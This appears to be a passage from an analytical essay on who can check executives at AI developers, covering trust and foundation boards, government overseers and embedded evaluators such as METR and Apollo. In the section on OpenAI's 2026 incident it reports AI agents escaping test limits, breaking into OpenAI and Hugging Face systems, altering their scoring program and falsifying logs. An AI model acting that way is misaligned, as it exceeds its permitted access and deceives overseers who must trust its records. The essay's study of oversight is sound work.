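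The listing appears to have moved the power to override the trust from investors to insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders, voting through their Class F share, and the employees, voting through Class E, can together overrule the trust. Consistent with this reading, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier reported that the employees' special stock would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Amazon and Google would have little say in overriding the trust because their Class N shares normally carry no votes.

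On this reading, the founders cannot abolish the check on themselves without help, which is a real safeguard. But that help would come from their own staff. Anthropic's employees could help overrule the trust by voting, without risking their jobs, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back. Many Anthropic employees also own ordinary shares, so they would lose money if the trust delayed a profitable model.

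Employees might still protect the trust. People who joined Anthropic because of its mission may side with trustees who can show that an executive has betrayed that mission. A formal vote also gives both sides time to present evidence, which OpenAI's directors never did. A secret ballot would let employees who doubted their leader say so without their colleagues knowing.

### A seven-seat board with one vacancy

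The trust's majority is only one seat, so a single vacancy removes it. Jay Kreps, a director the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, about a month after Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust its majority. As of early October, the trust had not replaced him.

Six directors remained, by loops's count. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Narasimhan held trust seats. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats filled by common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi held the one filled by preferred shareholders. If the trust's directors voted one way and the shareholders' directors voted the other, the board would split 3 to 3.

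loops reported that under that charter the chief executive could break a tie, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. On a question such as whether to release a model, Dario Amodei's side would then have won. On his own dismissal he would have had a conflict, so he could not have used the extra vote. But he would not have needed it, because a motion that gets only half the votes fails.

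Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing, so the tie-break remains in force only if the new charter includes it. A vacancy affects the vote count the same way whether or not it does. Under Delaware's default rule, a board acts by a majority of the directors present, as long as enough attend. The table applies that rule to a motion to dismiss the chief executive.

| Directors present | Votes needed | Directors the trust elected | Can they pass the motion alone? |
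|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4 | 4 | Yes, if all four agree |
| Six, with one trust seat vacant | 4 | 3 | No |
| Five, with one trust seat vacant and the chief executive absent | 3 | 3 | Yes, if all three agree |

Even with every seat filled, one hesitant director among the four is enough to keep the chief executive in office. With a vacancy, the result may depend on whether he stays in the room. This matters more because one of the trust's seats requires additional approval. If whoever must approve refused every candidate, that seat could stay empty and the trust would be back to three votes.

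A trust can avoid most of this trouble by filling seats quickly. It might keep a list of vetted candidates, or its rules could name a temporary director who takes over after 60 days. A vacancy among the trustees raises a similar problem, since two of four trustees could block the majority needed to act.

### The case for the trust and the case against it

Anthropic designed its trust around the fact that stockholders can normally replace directors who give up profit for safety. On the page introducing the trust, Anthropic describes it as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to the challenges of very powerful AI. Trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the directors they elect can vote to delay a product without fearing that investors will replace them.

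The founders' share is another way to protect the mission from public investors. KSL reports that Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the filing. The trust's role should grow as the founders leave. Once their share lapses, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

There is also a reasonable case for letting someone amend the trust. Nobody has run a company this large under such an arrangement, and trustees who choose their own successors could become as unaccountable as the Ben & Jerry's board. In the filing, Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It also says its directors would remain bound by the public benefit provisions even if someone without that mission obtained the trust's share.

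Critics doubt this obligation would restrain anyone. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the filing as giving the company "wiggle room" on its promise. A duty to balance several interests is hard to enforce because directors can defend almost any decision as a fair balance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put increasing pressure on the structure.

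Mowshowitz thinks the trustees make a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Their experience is in health, economics, physics and national security, and he is right that none is known mainly for AI safety work. This is a serious drawback if trustees must judge whether a model is dangerous, but a smaller one if their job is to pick good directors and replace those who fail. Bernanke and Shah have chosen and supervised senior people for years.

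Secrecy is the criticism that Anthropic could most easily answer. In October, loops noted that the trust agreement and a related voting agreement were private, and that the voting agreement might require the trust to choose directors in particular ways. Outsiders have little reason to trust a safeguard whose terms they cannot read, even if those terms are good.

The trust has appointed capable directors, but there is no public case of it replacing one, or of its directors outvoting the founders on something important. This could mean that the founders have behaved well, that directors settle disagreements in private, or that the trust would not resist the founders.

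### The OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26% of a new public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. Investors cannot vote them out, and neither can Altman on his own.

OpenAI needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, published the main conditions under which she would not object:

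- on safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits;
- the foundation, and not the company, keeps the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release;
- the chair of that committee may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors;
- within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board;
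- the attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The condition about two directors addresses the arrangement's weakest point. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the company's board, including Altman, also sat on the foundation's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was the only foundation director not on the company's board. The foundation could replace the company's directors if they failed to restrain Altman, but almost everyone voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

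The deadline for a second separate director fell in late October 2026. Meeting it would help only a little, because two separate directors on a foundation board of nine would still be outnumbered by the seven colleagues whose decisions they were supposed to review. They could ask questions and record objections, but they would need three of the seven to join them to remove anyone.

Overlap helps because directors who sit on both boards know what is going on in the company, while a separate foundation would face the same information gap as any outside board. The two boards also cannot blame each other for a failure. But these benefits do not require nearly complete overlap. Three shared directors out of nine could keep the foundation informed, and the other six would have no company decisions of their own to defend.

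The attorneys general are probably a more independent safeguard than the foundation. Neither Altman nor his investors can dismiss them, and they can take a charity to court. OpenAI's founders cannot amend the conditions by a staff vote. But attorneys general have many other duties and act after learning of a problem, so they are better placed to protect the rules than to notice an executive misusing a model.

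### When a foundation replaced a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark has shown that an appointing body can act forcefully. It controls about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, but owns about 28% of the capital. By 2025 the company had lost ground to an American rival, and its share price was less than half its peak.

The board removed the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, that May. In October the foundation decided the board needed extensive changes. The chairman, Helge Lund, and the other independent directors wanted to add some new members but keep more of the existing ones. The foundation and the independent directors could not agree, and Lund and six others, a majority of the twelve-member board, announced they would leave. In November the foundation used its votes to elect new directors, with its own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen,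 as chairman of the board.

It was clear to every director that the foundation had the final say. The company kept operating, and no employee revolt reversed the decision. The foundation had some advantages that OpenAI's board lacked in 2023. It had controlled the company for decades, its legal position was clear, and it had candidates ready. It was also replacing directors, to whom staff rarely have much personal loyalty.

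The Novo Nordisk case is less reassuring for a critical asset. The company's trouble was commercial, and anyone could see it in the share price. The foundation also owned a large stake, which gave it a strong financial reason to act, while Anthropic's trustees deliberately have none. Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, now leads both the company's board and the foundation that appoints it, so if he makes a mistake, the foundation's other members will have to correct their own chairman.

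Foundations of this kind do not generally seem quick to intervene. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often than other companies and survive longer. The lower turnover may reflect good managers and patient owners, or owners who are slow to notice bad managers.

### Overseers whom the government appoints

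A government can appoint overseers whom no company can dismiss, but politicians can still dismiss them. Recent events in the United States show that the law may do little to prevent this.

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email without doing either. Eight sued, and in September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that the dismissals broke the law. But she did not reinstate them, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. Because the law only delays removal, it gave them almost no protection once the president ignored it.

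That same January, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews government surveillance. Only one member remained, short of the quorum the board needs to make formal decisions. Two of the three sued. A judge ruled for them in May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The president was able to stop most of the board's work without abolishing it or appointing loyal members. Anthropic's vacant seat had a similar but milder effect.

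Stronger legal protection has also proved fragile. A 1914 law allows a president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without claiming any of those grounds, and lower courts ordered her reinstatement. In September the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could keep her out of office while it considered whether to overturn the 1935 decision.

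The dispute is about the president's constitutional authority over the executive branch, so it does not affect a private trust. Supporters of the president's position argue that officials with government power should answer to someone voters can remove. Their argument is serious and resembles Fried's complaint about the Ben & Jerry's board. But under the president's position, an American agency overseeing AI developers could lose its leaders whenever they displeased the president, including when the president was friendly with the company they were investigating.

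Private and public appointment tend to fail under pressure from different people. Executives, staff and investors can put pressure on a company's trustees, while a regulator's commissioners are more exposed to politicians. An executive would find it harder to defeat the trustees and the commissioners at once, which is a reason to have both.

### Which rules the evidence favours

The evidence most clearly supports keeping the leader out of both appointing and reappointing overseers. Besides the work on co-opted boards, some of this evidence comes from China, where listed companies must disclose when independent directors object to a proposal. Ma and Khanna (2016), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that directors were more likely to object after the chairman who appointed them had gone, and in the last 60 days before they or the chairman left. Some of those directors may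 have been leaving because of the dispute, but we would expect the same pattern if directors hold back while someone they depend on can still punish them.

A single long term has an advantage over short renewable ones because a director with one six-year term, for example, has no reappointment to lose. Staggered terms prevent a new chief executive from replacing the whole board quickly. An outside appointing body guards against the co-option that term limits can cause. The same argument for long terms applies to Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms and so depend on their colleagues for reappointment every year. A cautious majority could quietly drop a trustee who wanted to confront the founders.

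A badly chosen director can do more harm over a long term, so someone must be able to remove directors who are incompetent or dishonest. The appointing body should have that power and publish its reasons, while executives should have no vote. Most members of the appointing body should not sit on the company's board. Changing the rules that govern the body should require the consent of someone outside the company, such as an attorney general or a court, and a waiting period long enough for the public to object. Vacancies should be filled automatically after a fixed time.

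No organisation described here has all of these rules. Anthropic's trust is separate from the board and free of financial interest, but insiders can apparently overrule it. OpenAI's conditions involve outside officials, but its foundation is barely separate from the company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has used its power, but for commercial reasons. The evidence therefore covers the rules only separately, and they may work less well together. For instance, a trust that nobody inside the company can override might provoke the kind of walkout that a vote would have avoided.

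Researchers could use existing records to test how much the method of appointment matters. American companies must disclose when a director was chosen under an arrangement with an investor or another outsider. A study could match these directors with others who joined similar companies at the same time, under chief executives who had served equally long, and compare what happened after poor results or evidence of misconduct. It would also have to account for earlier performance, because investors often demand seats at companies already in trouble. Italy offers a cleaner comparison, because directors chosen by minority shareholders sit on the same boards as those chosen by the controlling shareholder and face the same decisions. If the minority's directors object no more often than the others, and their objections change nothing, the method of appointment matters less than Bebchuk and Hamdani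 believe.

Only a real disagreement would test whether a trust or foundation can check an AI developer's executives. The trust or foundation would have to replace a director, or back its directors against the chief executive, while the company was doing well and the staff supported its leader. If the decision still stood a year later, that would be better evidence than any charter. Trustees who never face such a choice may be excellent or useless, and they can tell which only if they know what the executives are doing with the model.

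## Whether direct access to the asset closes the information gap

Overseers who don't want to rely on executives for information need direct access to the asset, its records and its staff. Each form of access in the table removes one way for executives to control what a board learns.

| Form of access | What executives can no longer do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff who work for the board | Be the only people who can explain a test result | The staff may depend on the company's engineers for help |
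| An internal auditor who reports to the board | Decide which records to check | The auditor may miss a danger that no rule covers |
| Private conversations with employees | Choose who speaks to directors, or listen in | Employees may still fear for their jobs |
| Incident reports that go straight to directors | Delay bad news, soften it or leave it out | Directors may overlook one serious report among hundreds |
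| Inspectors on site | Tidy up before a visit | Inspectors may become friends with the people they watch |

In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive tells a strict board less. Direct access to the asset also eases this problem, because the board has other sources of information.

American boards already have much of this direct access for financial accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's audit committee to give employees a confidential way to complain about accounting, and lets the committee hire its own advisers at the company's expense. The NYSE also requires an internal audit function, but Nasdaq does not.

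California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, extends part of this idea to AI. It requires large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report serious dangers anonymously. The company must share these reports with its directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director whom a report accuses. Executives may therefore no longer withhold them from the board. But a developer can train and release a model in less than three months, so a report may reach directors after the release.

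### What happened when examiners stopped visiting

The best evidence that inspection changes conduct comes from banking, where government examiners read loan files and question staff. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche studied American savings institutions, which took deposits and mostly lent to home buyers. In 1983 the federal office that supervised these institutions in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff did not move with it, and the number of examinations fell sharply.

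The rules stayed the same, and the office moved for reasons unrelated to the institutions' conduct, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare these institutions with similar ones elsewhere to see what examinations had been preventing. With fewer examinations, the institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them later failed, at a higher cost to taxpayers. Texas and its neighbours also suffered an oil bust in the mid-1980s, which makes the failures harder to interpret than the lending decisions made before the bust.

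In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used records of Federal Reserve supervisors' hours to study the effects of closer inspection. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each district, so a bank can receive more of it simply because its district has few bigger banks. Banks that ranked among the largest in their district held less risky loans and had steadier results, especially in downturns, than similar banks that ranked lower in theirs. They did not grow more slowly or earn less, which counts against the common objection that close inspection holds a business back.

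Bank examiners can also give orders, so these studies measure access and authority together. A simple condition separates the two. Executives who care only about money will misuse an asset if

gain > d × s × penalty,

where d is the chance that overseers notice and s is the chance that they act once they have noticed. With an invented gain of $50 million and a penalty of $200 million, a 10% chance of detection is too low to deter anyone, even if overseers always act, because the expected penalty is only $20 million. Inspectors who raise d to 50% bring it to $100 million, and misuse no longer pays. But if overseers act on only one discovery in five, the expected penalty cannot exceed $40 million, even if they discover everything.

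### Overseers who knew and did not prevail

Few overseers have understood an asset as well as the General Advisory Committee did. This group of scientists advised the Atomic Energy Commission. Its chair, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and its members included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. The committee had access to classified weapons research and could check the physics itself.

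After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether the United States should start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members who attended the October meeting opposed it. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but the majority feared the result could become "a weapon of genocide". Three of the five commissioners also opposed a crash programme. In January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

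The case shows that even excellent information gives little power to a body that can only advise, but not that the committee should have won. The scientists' main objections were moral and strategic, and an elected president was entitled to disagree with them on those questions. In 1954 the commission also revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. Advisers who had followed his case could see that they might be punished for disagreeing.

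The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, had legal powers as well as access. The bank collapsed in March 2023, a day after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion. In a review published that April, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had recorded weaknesses in how it managed its cash and the risk from rising interest rates, but had long rated its management satisfactory. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action (a memorandum of understanding) and had not finished it when the bank failed.

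Barr concluded that supervisors did not fully grasp how serious the problems were and did not make the bank fix known problems quickly enough. He was reviewing his own institution, which might have tempted him to put more blame on the looser rules adopted before he arrived, and he did criticise those rules. But the open findings still support his conclusion about supervisors, because the examiners had most of the relevant facts and kept asking for improvements while the bank carried on.

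### Access that someone else can withdraw

Overseers can also lose their access to the asset. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the US Department of Energy on safety at nuclear weapons sites. The board keeps inspectors at major sites and publishes recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer but can reject.

In May 2018 the department issued an order that let officials withhold documents about decisions that were not final. The order also excluded facilities the department considered less hazardous, and defined the board's job as protecting the public outside the sites, which left out the workers inside them. The department presented the order as a clarification of roles, but the board said it conflicted with the law and held public hearings. In December 2019 Congress amended the law to spell out the board's right of access and to cover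 workers, and the department revised its order in 2020.

The board kept its access because Congress stepped in, which took a year and a half. An evaluator working under a voluntary agreement has no such protection, because the company is free to refuse access for any reason. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to give its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing.

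### The 2026 incident at OpenAI

A board that bypasses its executives may find that they lacked the information too. Between May and July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of OpenAI's internal training and security tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises an account of these events by a scientific panel that the United Nations set up. The agents bypassed network restrictions, passed messages between test runs that were supposed to be separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. When OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, they built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

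OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. For about two months, even an executive who wanted to tell the board everything could have reported only some odd network activity.

Anthropic had a similar gap in its knowledge because nobody had looked for the evidence in its files. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems.

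Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, so they saw little of this stage of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is not neutral, because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator. But its argument is sound, because nobody can find a problem in a training run by testing only the final model.

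It is much less certain that evaluators on site would have caught it in May. They would have seen the same traffic as the engineers and might have misread it in the same way. Their main advantage would have been time to investigate an unexplained connection, since engineers trying to finish a model have other priorities. The agents also altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. A board that wants reliable records therefore has to keep them where neither the executives nor the models can change them.

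### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee might have received an early warning. Altman was a member when OpenAI set it up in May 2024, but he left that September, when Zico Kolter became chair. The committee's power to halt a release, one of the attorney general's conditions in 2025, applies even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

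On paper, the committee has the strongest known power to stop a release of any oversight body at a leading AI developer. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group normally reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The committee can then ask for reports and reverse the decision. It has the right to see whatever it wants, but most of what it sees will have passed through managers first, unless it asks for the raw results or has staff who can find them.

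There is no public case of the committee halting a release. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in late 2025 whether it had ever done so, he declined to say, because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has delayed several models or approved every one.

Employees could tell the committee what managers leave out, if they felt safe doing so. In late 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee. They argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face incident.

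The letter gives only one side, and its authors acknowledge that other versions of events were circulating. But the committee could see a problem for its own work without deciding whether the dismissals were fair. If employees believed that three people had been dismissed for speaking to outsiders, some would probably keep quiet, even if that wasn't the real reason. The committee could have arranged private interviews with the remaining safety staff to find out.

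### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI developer give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Anthropic began giving METR this access the following month. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

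Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot block publication, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

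These terms let METR report something that readers of Anthropic's own publications would have missed. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less definite in the private report it showed METR. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

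METR also disagreed with Anthropic on the more important question of whether the company's models had already crossed its own early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. An outsider who could read only the public report would have had much less basis for the second conclusion.

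METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic withheld from the public a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgment, while at least knowing how much evidence is missing.

Anthropic's directors should not have to read the redacted version, because they can demand the full one from management. A safer rule would let METR send its complete findings to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, at the same time as it sends them to executives. The terms Сизов describes are about publication. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy required the chief executive and another senior official to share their reasons for a release with the board and the trust beforehand,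 along with any internal and external criticism. Directors would then learn of dissent, but they would hear it from the executives whose decision it concerned.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found one of the report's arguments inadequately supported, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with the review. It is hard to tell whether METR has changed a decision about a model, and METR has no power to stop a release.

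Some critics think the arrangement gives the public false comfort. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Its evaluators also face the same revolving door as other overseers.

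METR's November reports, published after Gyges wrote, weaken his charge that friendship would keep METR quiet. METR contradicted Anthropic on its warning threshold and told readers how much the company had cut. But he is right that METR lacks the authority of bank examiners, whom a bank can't ask to leave. Anthropic could end METR's access, and the main consequence would be embarrassment.

### OpenAI's four assessors

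Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators similar access. In November it announced agreements with four organisations, each with a narrower task:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers.
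- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will examine them during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Executives can still filter what these assessors learn. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who suspected an executive of misusing a model could hardly raise it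 with Apollo, because the company would learn of the conversation beforehand.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can report any refusal to confirm and how the refusal affects its conclusions. The rule makes some sense, since Sutskever's 2023 memo to the board relied partly on second-hand accounts that nobody had checked, and a requirement to confirm them might have improved it. But the organisation under examination does the confirming. Directors could also ask for the unconfirmed statements, clearly labelled, and have someone else check them.

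OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but it can't request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work as essential to the agreement. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

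Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He also compares Goodfire's role to contract work. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it might receive another offer.

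OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors investigate and publish, while OpenAI decides whether to release the model. If they found a serious danger before a release, their most useful step would be to tell the Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to stop it. A written right to do so would place little burden on OpenAI and would let the committee hear directly from the people with the best information.

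### What the companies' own policies promise

Most AI developers had promised even less by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

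Governance, which includes oversight by the board, had a median score of 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive in charge of risk, and the median score for having one was zero. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, without making clear who would make the final decision or hold a veto.

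A company that adopted the best governance practice already in use at any of the twelve would have scored 75%. Governance had the largest gap between typical and best practice in the review. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow these practices from other industries, whereas some methods for measuring AI risks don't exist yet. The low scores are harder to excuse because companies can appoint an auditor who reports to the board without waiting for new research.

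The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with good habits and a vague policy would score badly. They also predate two important changes in 2026, when Anthropic began publishing risk reports and let METR review them, and OpenAI brought in its four assessors. Both improve outside scrutiny, but neither gives the board its own auditor. Companies also have more reason to write vaguely, because a promise to "consider" something is hard to break and SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own policy.

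### A supervisor who can stop a system

Rosenbacke and colleagues try to supply the missing authority. They want companies to name a person responsible for each important decision, including decisions made long before a release, such as which incidents to treat as minor. A record made before the company acts would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the action. The public would see a summary, while a supervisor would see everything, including the names of the objectors.

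The supervisor would be a team inside the company with an employee's access, but with money from a fund to which all participating developers contribute. It could stop three kinds of action:

- starting a training run above a published size;
- releasing a model above a published level of capability;
- letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

The person with this power would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. A concern would go first to a named senior person in the company, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage.

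This design addresses the weakness that Gyges found in METR's position. It also gives the board a clear role, and its time limits stop a manager from delaying bad news indefinitely. But a senior person at the company still hears of each concern first. That works well when the concern is a faulty test, but not when it is an accusation against that person or the chief executive, so such accusations would need to go to the board first. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman for a similar reason.

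Named owners might also become too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing very sick patients, and would therefore judge whether a decision was reasonable at the time, whatever happened later. This would help, though few reviewers could completely ignore the outcome after a disaster.

The supervisor's power to stop a system would rest at first on a contract, though lasting authority would need a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a developer facing the loss of years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. The supervisor would then be in much the same position as OpenAI's board in 2023. The researchers suggest that insurers, investors and suppliers of computing power could refuse to deal with unsupervised developers. The suppliers probably have the most influence, since a model can't run without computers,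 but some of them also own shares in the developers.

The evidence for the proposal is mostly analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older safeguards, from football referees to product recalls, and ranked them by how well known they are. Famous safeguards tend to be the ones that survived, so the list can't show how often such arrangements fail. It does include failures, such as the supervision of Credit Suisse. The Swiss regulator worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies took their advice.

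The proposal's first step is easy enough to try without settling these doubts. A developer could publish who can stop a release, who can overrule that person, and whether anyone has ever used the power. OpenAI could do this for its safety committee without revealing anything about how its models work.

### Counting the decisions that changed

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. The number of decisions overseers stop is a poor measure, because a company with good overseers may fix problems before a stop is needed. Suppose two developers each record 200 important decisions in a year, and overseers challenge 40 at each. One developer changes 12 of the challenged decisions and the other changes none. The overseers at the second company may have raised weak objections, or strong ones that the company was free to ignore.

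To tell which, someone outside the company would have to read a random sample of the challenges, as well as some decisions that nobody challenged. They would also catch cheating, such as a manager proposing a reckless plan to withdraw it later, or a friendly overseer raising trivial objections that the company was happy to accept.

The record should also show how long information takes to reach the board. For each serious incident, a company could publish the dates on which an employee first noticed something, someone understood it, and a director heard of it. In OpenAI's 2026 incident, about two months passed between noticing and understanding. If giving directors their own technical staff shortened that delay, access would be helping the company understand its models. If it shortened the delay between someone understanding the problem and a director hearing of it, access would be stopping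 executives from filtering what directors hear.

Serious incidents may be too rare to give a quick answer, so a board could stage harmless ones. With the directors' permission, a trusted engineer might use an executive's account to make an unauthorised but safe query to a restricted model. The board could then see whether anyone reported it, how quickly, and whether the report arrived unchanged. Several companies could give their directors direct access on randomly chosen dates and run these tests before and after. If reports arrived no sooner, the critics would be right that access alone does not close the gap. If reports arrived sooner but the published record showed no increase in changed decisions, the remaining problem would be the board's lack of authority.
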